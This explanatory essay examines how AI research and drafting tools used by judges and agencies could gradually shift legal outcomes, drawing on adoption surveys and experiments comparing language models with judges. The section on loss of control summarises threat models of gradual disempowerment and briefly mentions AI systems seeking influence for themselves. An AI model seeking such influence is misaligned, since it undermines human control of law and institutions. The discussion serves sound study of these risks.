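# How AI tools in courts, agencies and legislatures could shift legal outcomes gradually

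## Where do courts, agencies and legislatures already use AI?

Judges, government officials and legislators have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to find the relevant law, summarise files, sort claims and write first drafts, work that clerks, caseworkers and drafting staff used to do. People still make the decisions, but a tool can systematically favour one kind of outcome, argument or source over another. If enough people follow such a tool, the pattern of legal outcomes could shift over some years even though each decision looks acceptable. Whether this is a practical concern depends partly on how many decision-makers use the tools and for which parts of the job.

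Most of the new tools run on a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to answer questions and write documents. ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot are general-purpose examples. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting a plausible next piece of text, so on its own it can produce a convincing citation to a case that does not exist. Legal publishers such as LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns the research service Westlaw, therefore connect a model to a database of real cases and statutes. The software searches the database for passages that match the user's question and gives the best matches to the model, which writes an answer with links to them. This reduces invented cases but does not eliminate them. The software also chooses which sources to retrieve, and how to describe them, before a judge reads anything.

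### How a decision comes about, and where AI enters

In a court, the parties file their claims, arguments and evidence, and the judge works out what happened and which law applies. Some of that law comes from statutes and some from precedent, the earlier decisions that courts must or normally do follow in similar cases. The law often gives the judge discretion to choose among several lawful outcomes, for example when setting the length of a prison sentence. The judge then issues an order or a written opinion, and the losing side may appeal, asking a higher court to correct the result. Appeal judges look mainly for legal mistakes and usually leave reasonable uses of discretion alone. In many courts, law clerks or staff attorneys do much of the reading and write memos for the judge.

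AI can now be used at most of these stages. *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026) describes how Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas, uses it. He gives the filings to a tool that produces a timeline of the case, which used to take a clerk up to an hour. Before a hearing, he might ask the tool for questions to put to a lawyer or for weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument. In areas of law he knows well, he sometimes has it draft the ruling after he has decided the outcome. Samantha Jessner, a judge in Los Angeles, asks a similar tool for the controlling authorities on a subject. Christopher Patterson, who heads a Florida trial court, uses one to check whether the law supports what the parties have filed. All three told Wu that they do not rely on AI to decide how to rule.

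An AI draft written after the judge has decided can change the wording of the decision and perhaps the reasons. An AI timeline or list of weak points comes earlier, while the judge is still forming a view, which leaves more room for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it.

Agencies decide individual matters, such as benefit claims and visa applications, and many also write general rules under statutory powers. Staff sort each claim by type or urgency (triage), then a caseworker compares the evidence with the legal criteria and sends a decision. The claimant can usually ask for a review and later go to a tribunal or court. To make a rule, a US agency normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers the significant ones and issues a final text with reasons. AI tools can triage claims, summarise files, draft decision letters,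 group comments and draft replies to them. *IA já está em 59% dos órgãos públicos* (Camargo, 2026) reports that 59% of federal and state bodies in Brazil already use AI in some form, compared with 27% of municipal governments.

Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, asked the model Claude Fable 5 whether a US federal environmental council had properly answered objections when it withdrew a set of regulations. In 18 minutes, the model found the file of 88,800 public comments, downloaded and processed more than 500,000 words of them, and produced a memorandum with checkable citations. When the researchers reviewed its steps, they found that it had retrieved only the top ten results for each search, so it may have missed many relevant comments. Someone who read only the memorandum would not have known this.

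A statute begins when a legislator or ministry turns a policy idea into instructions for professional drafters, who check existing law and write a bill. Committees hear evidence and amend the bill, and then the full legislature votes. AI tools are suited to searching existing law, summarizing evidence for committees and writing first drafts of bills and amendments. Fewer people shape the wording of statutes than decide court cases, but that wording binds every judge and official who later applies it.

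### What US federal judges report

The best figures on adoption come from courts, and the most careful of them come from a survey that Northwestern University ran in December 2025. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, drew a random sample of 502 from a list of 1,738 active federal judges, in proportion to the numbers of bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges. They emailed each one a five-minute questionnaire, and 112 replied (22.3%). Linna said in Northwestern's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* that, as far as the team knew, nobody had surveyed a random sample of federal judges about AI before. Rodriguez, the Texas judge with the timelines, is one of the paper's five authors, but he saw the answers only after the Northwestern researchers had removed identifying details.

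More than 60% of the judges who replied had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work. Only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Another 19.6% used one monthly and 19.6% rarely, while 38.4% had never used any. Westlaw's AI research features were the most popular (38.4% had used them), ahead of ChatGPT (28.6%). A separate question, which 110 judges answered, concerned what they used AI for:

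| Use in the judge's own work | Share | Number of judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal research | 30.0% | 33 |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% | 17 |
| Drafting documents not filed in cases | 7.3% | 8 |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% | 5 |
| Editing documents filed in cases | 2.7% | 3 |
| Drafting documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions | 1.8% | 2 |
| Making decisions | 1.8% | 2 |
| "I don't use AI in my work" | 50.9% | 56 |

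The last row does not match the 38.4% who had never used a listed tool. Fifteen judges said they did not use AI in their work, though a few questions earlier they had reported using one of the tools, three of them weekly. Jaitley and colleagues suggest that these judges made an oversight or used the tools only very occasionally. Some judges may also not think of an AI feature as AI when it is part of a research service they have used for decades.

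Law clerks and other staff seem to use the tools somewhat more than judges do, since 39.8% of judges said others in their chambers used AI for legal research. That number is probably too low, because judges do not always know whether their staff use AI, and one answered "I don't know." A third of the judges permit AI use in chambers, 20.4% formally prohibit it, 17.6% discourage it and 24.1% have no official policy.

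If the 112 judges who replied resemble the 390 who did not, the true share who had used an AI tool would lie between 53% and 70%, a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. But nobody knows how the two groups differ. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to answer, or users may have preferred to keep quiet. The 69 judges who reported any use make up 14% of the 502 in the sample, and if everyone who did not reply were also a user, the share would be 91%. Neither extreme is likely, but without some assumption about the judges who did not reply, the data cannot rule out any share in between. The survey suggests that a good many federal judges had tried AI by the end of 2025 and that most of those who reported using it did so less than weekly. Comparisons between types of judge are even less reliable, since only 31 bankruptcy judges and six appeals judges took part.

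Self-reports can also miss the kind of influence that could shift outcomes gradually. A judge who asks a tool for the leading cases, reads the ones it lists and then rules will honestly tick "legal research" and leave "inform decisions" blank, although the list may have affected the ruling. Thomsen (2026), in *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds*, writes that the vast majority of judges said their use of AI does not affect their rulings, which goes further than their survey answers. The 30% who use AI for research are probably a better guide to its possible influence on outcomes than the two judges who draft orders with it. The survey did not measure whether AI use changed any result.

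It also leaves out state courts, which hear most American cases. Michael Navin, a consultant at the National Center for State Courts, told Wu in April 2026 that state courts were adopting AI but were still at an early stage.

### England and Wales

American judges who use AI mostly get it themselves, through a research subscription or a personal account, while in England and Wales the court system provides it. Judges there have had access to Microsoft's Copilot Chat through their internal computer platform since April 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence & justice*, a review for the Nuffield Foundation (Sargeant, 2026). In September 2025 a judge of the First-tier Tribunal, which hears tax appeals among other cases, became the first in England and Wales to confirm using it in a reported decision. The judge had Copilot summarise the parties' documents but did all the evaluation without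 AI.

Lord Justice Birss, the lead judge for AI, has described four current uses: transcribing speech, spotting combinations of details that could identify someone in an anonymised judgment, finding internal inconsistencies in a draft judgment, and searching emails and files. None of these involves asking a model what the law is. *AI and the Judiciary*, by the law firm Wiggin, summarises the official guidance as saying that judges may find AI helpful for condensing long texts and for administration, but should be wary of using it for legal research or analysis, the use American judges report most often.

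The senior judiciary expects AI use to grow. Sir Geoffrey Vos, head of the civil courts, said in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2026) that lawyers and judges would come to use AI in every aspect of their work. The Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (October 2026) says that AI will "support but not replace" judicial decisions.

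### Products for courts and arbitrators

Some companies now sell AI tools specifically to judges. The most prominent in the United States is Learned Hand, a start-up whose product combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to write research memos and draft orders. The company calls the product an AI clerk and told Wu that trial courts in ten states and the Michigan Supreme Court were using it.

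Two California courts began testing an AI tool in February 2026, and CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026) describes their contracts. Los Angeles County is paying about $314,000. Six judges and their research attorneys there use the tool mainly to research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings, the provisional decisions that California judges often release before a hearing. Under Riverside County's $10,000 agreement, seven attorneys use it mostly for research memos and not for tentative rulings. A Los Angeles spokesperson said that the court tests the tool on motions that judges have already decided, but the contract also allows its use in live cases and on some criminal motions, including requests to exclude evidence and challenges to past convictions.

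Learned Hand says it tests for bias and accuracy, but it had published no results by May 2026. Both courts require disclosure only when AI has written an entire document, so a litigant might not be told if the judge started from an AI memo and edited an AI draft. One Los Angeles judge, speaking anonymously, feared that if AI were used on claims of racial bias in convictions, courts would "get stuck to that initial analysis". The court says this use has not begun.

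AI now drafts some decisions in arbitration, where the parties agree to have a private arbitrator decide their dispute instead of a court. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a large provider of arbitration services, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued on documents alone. The system analyses the claims and evidence and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews before issuing it. Courts can overturn awards only on narrow grounds, and most awards stay private, so outsiders would have less chance of noticing a bias in this system than in one used by a court.

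Courts elsewhere have built their own tools. Ferrari (2026) describes Chinese courts that use software to find similar cases and draft judgments. According to Ho and Martin, South Korea's Supreme Court is using internal court data to develop a language model for sentencing, at a cost of more than $7 million.

### The newest figures, from Brazil

Brazil's courts face an enormous backlog and took up AI early. The National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees them, has tracked their use of it. In the council's 2024 report, about half of judges and court staff said they had tried generative AI, the kind that produces text (Justen 2026). In November 2025 the council collected data from 51 courts (CNJ 2025). The resulting count includes 82 projects that generate content such as summaries and draft decisions (CNJ, *Mapeamento de IA no Poder Judiciário*, 2025). Of all the projects counted, 92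 (58.6%) were already in regular use. By July 2026, Camargo reported AI in 94% of judicial bodies.

These numbers are counts of different things (people who have tried a tool, projects, institutions), so together they do not show growth over time. The latest news is about judges themselves. In *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna*, published on 2 December 2026, Motta (2026) reported from the council's data that judges' use of AI had soared and that only 5.5% of them systematically disclose it. Anyone comparing Brazilian rulings made with and without AI would often be unable to tell from the rulings which were which.

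## What is the argument that outcomes could shift without a visible failure?

If nobody can tell which rulings AI has influenced, the pattern of outcomes could change for years before anyone traced the change to AI. The argument that AI tools could cause such a gradual shift has six premises.

1. AI tools have a lean: they systematically favour some outcomes, arguments or sources.
2. Judges and officials take up part of that lean in what they decide.
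3. Many offices use the same few tools, so their decisions move in the same direction.
4. The decisions that move are close cases, in which the law and facts would let a competent decision-maker go either way, so each result is defensible.
5. Legal decisions shape later ones.
6. Existing checks on legal decisions examine one case at a time.

The argument doesn't require anyone to intend the result, or any tool to make an error that a lawyer could point to. All six of its premises are at least partly empirical, so evidence could refute any of them.

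A tool has a lean if its errors favour one side more often than the other. Random errors, such as wrongly favouring the landlord in one eviction case and the tenant in the next, may harm two people but leave the overall pattern of outcomes about the same. Researchers can test for a lean by giving the tool a large set of case files that judges have already decided without it. If the tool sides with landlords about as often as the judges did, it has no overall lean on that kind of case, even if it gets many individual cases wrong.

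Uptake is how far a human decision moves towards what the tool suggests. It could be zero even in a court where everyone uses AI. The Texas judge Xavier Rodriguez, for example, says he does not rely on AI to decide cases. If comparable cases came out the same way with and without the tool, that would mean judges in general do not rely on it to decide, and the argument would fail at this step.

The premise about shared tools matters because different leans could otherwise cancel out. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects developers to build legal AI agents on a handful of underlying models, since the leading models are notably better than the rest. The same model might then help to draft a statute and later help a judge to interpret it. Kolt warns of a "legal monoculture", in which the values and quirks of a few models affect the work of many offices. The tools already in use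 give mixed evidence. Judges in England and Wales all have access to the same Copilot Chat, while the American start-up Learned Hand combines models from three companies. But a vendor that mixes models still writes the instructions and chooses the sources for all its customers, and those choices could also produce a shared lean. The premise would fail if the tools in different courts gave clearly different answers to the same close cases.

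The premise about close cases is partly true by definition, because either result in a close case is lawful and an appeal court will usually leave it alone. Evidence is needed on how many cases are close and whether the tools mainly affect those. If the tools often changed the result in clear cases, judges would be making legal errors, losing parties would appeal, and the failure would be visible. A judge may also not realise that a case is close. If a tool returns five precedents for the landlord and misses two good ones for the tenant, the case looks easy, but a ruling for the landlord is still defensible because a judge who had read all seven might have decided the same way.

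A tool can shift outcomes even without precedent if it stays in use and leans the same way year after year. The fifth premise adds that the shift could grow or outlast the tool. This would not happen automatically, because many trial rulings bind no other court. The premise would be false if later judges, lawyers and officials took no notice of the AI-assisted decisions.

The sixth premise is the easiest to check. Appeals, complaints and searches for invented citations each deal with one decision. Anyone can ask a court or agency whether it also compares its overall results before and after adopting a tool. A court or agency that made this comparison and acted on what it found would be an exception to the premise.

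### A worked example

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how large a gradual shift could be:

shift = share of cases using the tool × share of those cases that are close × uptake × lean

In a hypothetical state, courts decide 100,000 disputes a year between landlords and tenants. Judges use the same AI tool in 60% of them, and 30% of those are close, which makes 18,000 close cases with the tool. Without it, judges would have decided half of these, or 9,000, for the landlord. The tool favours the landlord in 70% of them, so its lean, the difference between those two rates, is 0.2.

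If judges followed the tool every time, landlords would win 12,600 of the 18,000. But suppose that uptake is 0.5, so that judges move only halfway from their own 50% towards the tool's 70%. Landlords then win 60%, or 10,800. That is 1,800 more than before, or 1.8 percentage points of all 100,000 cases:

0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.018

All of these numbers are invented. They are useful mainly for seeing what happens when one of them changes.

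| What changes | Calculation | Extra wins for landlords per 100,000 cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (the example above) | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 1,800 |
| Judges use the tool in only 2% of cases | 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 60 |
| Only 2% of the cases are close | 0.6 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 120 |
| Judges almost ignore the tool | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.02 × 0.2 | 72 |
| The tool has almost no lean | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.02 | 180 |
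| Judges use the tool in every case and follow it fully | 1 × 0.3 × 1 × 0.2 | 6,000 |

The four factors multiply, so if one is close to zero, nearly all of the effect disappears, however large the others are. The case for a shift therefore needs evidence for all four, and a sceptic can rebut it by showing that any one of them is tiny.

The first factor is a share of cases, so the share of American federal judges who reported having used an AI tool is the wrong figure for it. Many of those judges used one only occasionally, and the share of cases in which AI played any part was probably much lower.

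The formula also omits things that could change the result. Judges may turn to AI most when a case is difficult, which would raise the second factor. If half of the cases in which judges used the tool were close, the result would be 3,000 instead of 1,800. Opposite leans can cancel out. If half of the judges who use AI switched to a second tool with an equally strong lean towards tenants, about 900 cases would move each way, with no change in the total. The calculation covers only one year, so it leaves out any effect of that year's rulings on the next.

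An individual judge would find the change hard to notice. A judge who used the tool in 300 cases a year would have about 90 close ones, and landlords would win 54 of those instead of 45, which is less than one extra win a month. Nobody, including the judge, could identify the nine extra wins, because any one of the 54 landlords might have won without the tool.

The calculation also does not show that the shift is bad. Judges deciding without the tool may have been unfair to landlords, in which case the tool would be correcting an older bias. But a legislature might want to decide openly on a change of this size in who wins eviction cases, and here the change would have come from a choice of software.

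### From a change in who wins to a loss of control

The claim so far has been that AI tools could measurably change who wins. Several writers have made the much stronger claim that people could gradually lose control of the law, with judges and legislators still signing decisions that they no longer really determine.

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) described how AI might fail without a sudden catastrophe. He argued that trial and error works well for goals people can measure quickly, such as reducing reported crimes, but badly for goals that are hard to measure, such as preventing crime. He expected machine learning, in which software improves by trying many possibilities, to widen this gap. Legislation would get better at seeming to solve problems, and police forces would get better at reducing complaints and making people feel safe, eventually by hiding their failures.

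In Christiano's scenario, people would at first notice such failures and choose better measures. Later the system becomes too complicated for them to correct, and there may be no "discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails". The early stages would resemble familiar problems such as corporate lobbying, and people would be getting richer, so well-informed observers could honestly disagree about whether anything was wrong.

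Christiano did not discuss judges, and his mechanism differs from a lean in a research tool. The nearest equivalent in a court would be a vendor that keeps adjusting its product to raise judges' satisfaction scores or cut the hours spent on each case. Its memos would become quicker to read and more convincing, but not necessarily more balanced. Christiano also assumed that developers had failed to build AI that tries to do what its users want. A gradual shift could happen without that failure, since a research tool could have a lean simply because its database contains more decisions from one kind of court than from another. The second half of his essay describes a different danger, in which AI systems seek influence for themselves and bring about a sudden breakdown.

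*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader argument about the economy, culture and the state. It argues that these systems serve people fairly well because people influence them deliberately, for example by voting, and because the systems need human work to run. In government, that work includes officials, who apply laws with some discretion, and soldiers, who can refuse orders. If AI did this work, governments would depend less on their citizens and might serve them less well. The paper compares this situation to that of rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and need their citizens' taxes less.

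The paper covers the legal system in only three short paragraphs. It says that AI already helps to draft contracts and analyse legal documents, and could conceivably play a significant role in drafting legislation, interpreting laws and deciding cases. This could reduce human discretion and make the law so complex that people struggle to deal with it directly. Elsewhere, the paper describes a milder stage, in which politicians ostensibly make the decisions but ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and "what the law even is". In a more extreme stage, citizens live under rules that they cannot understand without AI.

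Kulveit and colleagues argue that society can drift away from what people want even when every AI system does the job it was given and none plots against anyone. Institutions adopt AI because it is useful. This part of their paper comes closest to the argument about courts, where a tool could work exactly as advertised while overall outcomes shifted. They support it with general reasoning and historical comparisons, and offer no data from courts.

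Hartzog and Silbey, two law professors at Boston University, are even more pessimistic. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, they argue that AI damages institutions when people use it as designed, whatever its makers intend. People lose the skills they hand over to machines, moral choices move from the institution to the software's developers, and colleagues have less contact with one another. The shift in moral choices is the most relevant here because once a rule about who gets what is inside the software, the people it affects may not know it exists, and so cannot argue about it or ask for an exception.

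The essay's legal examples differ from a gradual shift because the people affected know that a machine was involved and that nobody can give them reasons, so they have something definite to challenge. In one, a tax authority demands $100,000 because its AI system found unpaid taxes, and no official knows exactly how it found them. In the other, a judge imposes an unusually long sentence and explains that an AI system calculated it. In a gradual shift, the judge would read an AI memo, agree with it and give full legal reasons, so the losing party would have no such complaint.

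Kolt worries that law and AI will come to shape each other. Many proposals for controlling AI rely on making it obey the law. If AI also helps write and interpret the law, that control becomes circular, because AI is helping to make the rules that govern it. Kolt compares this to the corporation, a legal invention that became powerful enough to influence legislation for its own purposes. Kolt thinks this slow mutual influence might disempower people even if AI systems never received legal rights.

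For that last step, however, Kolt quotes the legal passage from Kulveit and colleagues and adds no separate evidence, so the two works should not count as independent support. Kolt is also writing mainly about future AI agents that outperform people and act with little supervision, which is very different from a judge using a subscription research tool.

Proving the modest claim would not prove the strong one. If someone noticed that landlords were winning 1.8 points more often, the courts could change the tool or the legislature could change the law. People would lose control only if they were also unable or unwilling to reverse the change, perhaps because too few lawyers still knew how to work without AI. The strong claim could come true even with no change in who wins. If judges approved whatever a perfectly neutral tool recommended, they would have stopped deciding cases, even though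 outcomes stayed the same and the statistics on them looked reassuring.

### Why AI's effect on the law might stay small

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the best-known case against expecting rapid change from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they call normal technologies even though both transformed society. They expect AI's largest effects to take decades, because new methods have to become usable products that people then have to adopt. They also expect people and organisations to stay in control, and more and more human work to consist of directing and checking AI.

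Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) apply this view to law in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*. They ask whether AI will help clients get the results they want for less money, but the three obstacles they identify could also limit AI's influence on outcomes. First, American states forbid non-lawyers to do legal work, which discourages companies from offering AI legal advice to the public. Second, lawyers work against each other, so if AI helps both sides write better arguments, much of the advantage cancels out. Third, human judges need time, and Curl and colleagues do not want to remove this obstacle because they think people should keep deciding cases.

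Opposing lawyers are probably the best reason to doubt that a tool's lean would reach the final decision. If a judge's AI tool misses the tenant's best precedent, the tenant's lawyer has every reason to cite it, and the judge then has to address it. Judges are also used to discounting one-sided arguments. In a dispute with good lawyers on both sides, uptake might be close to zero even if the tool had a strong lean, and so would the whole product in the formula.

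When one side is absent or has no lawyer, there may be nobody to point out what an AI tool missed. This is common in debt collection. Curl and colleagues report that more than 70% of defendants in American debt collection lawsuits lose because they never respond, and such lawsuits made up 37% of civil filings in Michigan's district courts by 2019. Even good lawyers can respond only to what they see, and they normally don't see memos prepared for the judge. Opposing lawyers therefore offer the least protection in high-volume courts, where a small bias in the tool would affect the most people.

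Judges' limited time could also increase their reliance on AI. Curl and colleagues cite a very rough prediction by the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel that AI will increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold. Judges could respond by making it harder to sue, taking longer over cases, delegating more to assistants or using AI themselves. Curl and colleagues seem to take this pressure seriously, since they warn judges not to adopt AI merely to keep up.

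Slow institutional procedures protect against some kinds of AI better than others. A court may need years to approve an automated system for deciding claims, but a judge can start using an AI feature as soon as it appears in a familiar research service such as Westlaw.

The latest statement of the opposing view does not rule out a shift in outcomes without a visible failure. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will determine how fast its effects occur. They describe existing institutions as a source of stability that also needs serious reform, and they criticise people who treat those institutions as fixed. They do not suggest that courts in their present form would notice a small shift in outcomes.

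Their argument counts more against the strong claim, because slow adoption would give people time to see a loss of control coming and prevent it. The modest claim requires only an ordinary research tool, many routine cases and judges who give the tool's suggestions some weight. Slow adoption would delay this shift and keep it smaller at first, but the extra time would help only if someone was measuring the outcomes.

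## Do AI tools favour some legal outcomes over others?

The best evidence so far on whether AI tools favour some legal outcomes comes from experiments in which judges and then a language model decided the same case. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and the independent researcher Shivam Saran ran two such experiments. In both, most of the models were more formalist than the judges, meaning they were more inclined to apply the stated legal rule without weighing sympathy, policy or consequences.

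### A war-crimes appeal

The first experiment in *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reused materials that Spamann and Klöhn had given to 31 US federal judges. The case closely followed a real one from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A commander had supported an army that attacked civilians, and a trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting its crimes. His appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that he had specifically directed his help towards those crimes.

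Each judge received one of four versions of the file. Two contained an earlier decision that no such proof was necessary, which supported upholding the conviction, and the other two contained a decision that it was necessary. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The precedents were persuasive but not binding, so a judge could lawfully decide either way.

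Posner and Saran gave each version to OpenAI's GPT-4o 25 times. When the precedent supported the conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while only about 40% of the judges did. When the precedent was the same but the defendant was unsympathetic, all the judges upheld it, as did GPT-4o in 24 of 25 runs. The judges' votes appeared to depend on how sympathetic the defendant was, but none of their written explanations mentioned sympathy.

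GPT-4o did not always follow precedent either. It upheld about 76% of convictions when the precedent supported reversal, compared with 98% when the precedent supported upholding them. Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards affirming, possibly because most real appeals fail. When they asked the model to assess the trial judgment as a legal scholar instead of deciding the appeal as a judge, it disagreed with the conviction much more often where the precedent supported reversal. A research tool with this bias would favour whichever side had won at trial, and a vendor could strengthen or weaken the bias by changing a line of the tool's instructions, perhaps without realising it.

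Other instructions had less effect than one might expect. When told to decide like a legal realist, who accepts that judges also respond to morality and policy, GPT-4o still upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction and only added policy reasons for doing so.

One weakness of the experiment is that GPT-4o could not read the whole file. The trial judgments averaged about 164,000 words, so the model worked from summaries, which may have left out some of the details that made the defendant likeable. Several newer models could read everything. Of these, Meta's Llama 4 Scout responded to sympathy, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro did not. Across the four versions, Gemini's rate of upholding convictions differed from the judges' by an average of nearly 60 percentage points, compared with 21 for GPT-4o.

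### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

Because few judges ever see a war-crimes appeal, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated the exercise in *Silicon Formalism* with a routine question, using an experiment that Klerman and Spamann ran with 61 federal judges in 2017 and 2018. In the case, a driver crashes and his friend in the passenger seat is terribly injured. A court has valued her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law would give her the full amount, while Kansas law at the time capped such damages at $250,000. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

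Which state's law applies depends on where the court sits. Wyoming courts apply the law of the state where the accident happened, which is a clear rule. South Dakota courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which is a standard and so leaves more to judgment. Klerman and Spamann interpreted the standard to mean the state where both people lived at the time of the accident. They created eight versions of the case by varying the court, which of two states the accident happened in (both people always lived in the other), and which person was more sympathetic, for example by making one a paramedic or a drug dealer.

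Each judge decided one version and had 50 minutes. GPT-5 decided each version 25 times, or 200 times in all. Combining the sympathetic and unsympathetic versions leaves four situations:

| Court | Accident | Both lived in | Law the design treats as correct | Judges who chose it | GPT-5 runs that chose it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska (no cap) | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
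| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas (cap) | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas (cap) | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska (no cap) | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |

GPT-5 followed the designated law in 100% of its runs, while the judges followed it in 52% of their decisions. Sympathy had no statistically significant effect on either.

The 52% figure is hard to interpret because the two courts' laws differ in content as well as form. Wyoming has a rule that looks to the place of the accident, while the other court has a standard that looks to the parties' home. If judges comply more often in Wyoming, that could be because rules bind them more tightly or because they think the place of the accident should matter. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, as Klerman and Spamann recognised and Posner and Saran repeat. The second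 explanation has some support, since 36 of the 61 judges chose the law of the accident state although the design called for it in only 13 cases.

Posner and Saran also doubt that the South Dakota standard has only one correct answer. The materials allowed a judge to consider other connections, such as where the injury occurred, and even which state had the better law. If they are right, some of the judges counted as wrong were using lawful discretion. In Wyoming, where the law was clearest, 10 of 13 judges (77%) followed it. The gap between 77% and 100% is much smaller than the headline figure suggests, and it is based on only 13 judges.

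Results for other models varied widely. The table combines both experiments. In the war-crimes columns, "yes" means that changing the precedent or the defendant's character had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction. Posner and Saran ran that experiment at more than one setting for the randomness of a model's answers, and some results depended on the setting.

| Decision-maker | Car accident: followed designated law | War crimes: responded to precedent | War crimes: responded to sympathy |
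| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US federal judges | 52% | No | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 100% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | Yes | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | Yes | Reversed at one setting |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Yes | No |
| o4-mini | 79% | Yes | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | Reversed at one setting | At one setting |

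GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it always followed South Dakota's standard and never followed Wyoming's rule. It chose the law of the state where both people lived every time, whatever the court's own law said. An older model can therefore have a strong lean that is very different from formalism. The two models with perfect scores were the newest in the test, and Posner and Saran expect the trend towards formalism to continue. Courts can now use newer models than any of these, and neither experiment included one of Anthropic's Claude models.

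The experiments also provide little evidence about demographic or political lean. They tested the effect of sympathy, and neither varied race, sex or political affiliation on its own. In the war-crimes files, the defendant's nationality changed together with his remorse, so a model that treated the two men differently might have been responding to either. Finding out which would require a paired test, with two files that differ only in one of those details.

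### How a tool without errors could change who wins

The judges in the car-accident case seem to have disliked the cap. Under the study's design, the law required the cap in 28 of the 61 cases, but judges applied it in only 19. Those 19 were 9 of the 28 cases where the law required it (32%) and 10 of the 33 where it did not (30%), so the law made almost no difference to how often an injured plaintiff lost $500,000.

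If GPT-5 had decided the same 61 files, ten plaintiffs whose damages the judges had wrongly capped would have received the full amount, and 19 whose damages the judges had not capped would have had them capped. That is a net change of nine cases, or 15 percentage points, in favour of defendants. Awards would have fallen by $4.5 million in total, about $74,000 per case. GPT-5 would have made no mistakes by the experiment's definition, and none of the 19 plaintiffs would have had good grounds for appeal.

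This lean is measured relative to the judges, which is the comparison that matters for a gradual shift. It is an upper limit on the shift in these files, because it assumes that judges would follow the tool completely. The result also comes from 61 people, and the apparent lean against the cap could be chance. Posner and Saran say they cannot be sure of it, though they point out that fourteen state supreme courts have struck down similar caps.

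Replacing one model with another could have a similar effect. In an earlier run of the experiment, GPT-4o made 21 errors, all in South Dakota cases where the standard pointed to Kansas law, and all of them let the plaintiff avoid the cap. It mentioned the cap in its reasoning in a third of these decisions. GPT-5 made no such errors. A court that relied on GPT-4o and then switched to GPT-5 would have started awarding less to some injured people, although no statute or precedent had changed.

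Formalism favours whoever benefits from the written rule, which can be either side in a civil or criminal case. Posner and Saran discuss a 2018 study of bail in New York by Kleinberg and colleagues, which used simpler prediction software, not a language model. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court, but many also considered the seriousness of the crime and public safety. Kleinberg and colleagues calculated that following the software's predictions could cut jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime, so keeping to the legal test would have helped defendants.

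### Is that a harm?

The best argument for the formalist tool is that people with the same case should get the same result. In one version of the car-accident experiment, 13 judges read the same file about a sympathetic plaintiff, an accident in Kansas and a court in South Dakota. Six chose Kansas law and seven chose Nebraska law, so the plaintiff's award was either $250,000 or $750,000, depending on the judge.

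Real decisions can vary even more. *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study of US asylum cases by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, found that one judge in Miami's immigration court granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another in the same building granted it to 88%. Differences that large are hard to defend as wise discretion. Anyone who objects to an AI tool because it would change the pattern of outcomes has to explain why the existing pattern deserves protection.

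Legal realists answer that a rule cannot anticipate every case, and that judges who soften it can prevent results almost nobody would want. Judges' resistance to a rule can also be part of how law develops. In 2019, after the judges had taken part, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap used in the experiment, ruling that it violated the right to a jury trial. A tool that applied every rule exactly as written would give courts fewer reasons to reconsider a bad one. Zhang and Xu (2025) argue in *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* that consistency may also reduce public support in cases that depend on values, though their argument is mostly theoretical.

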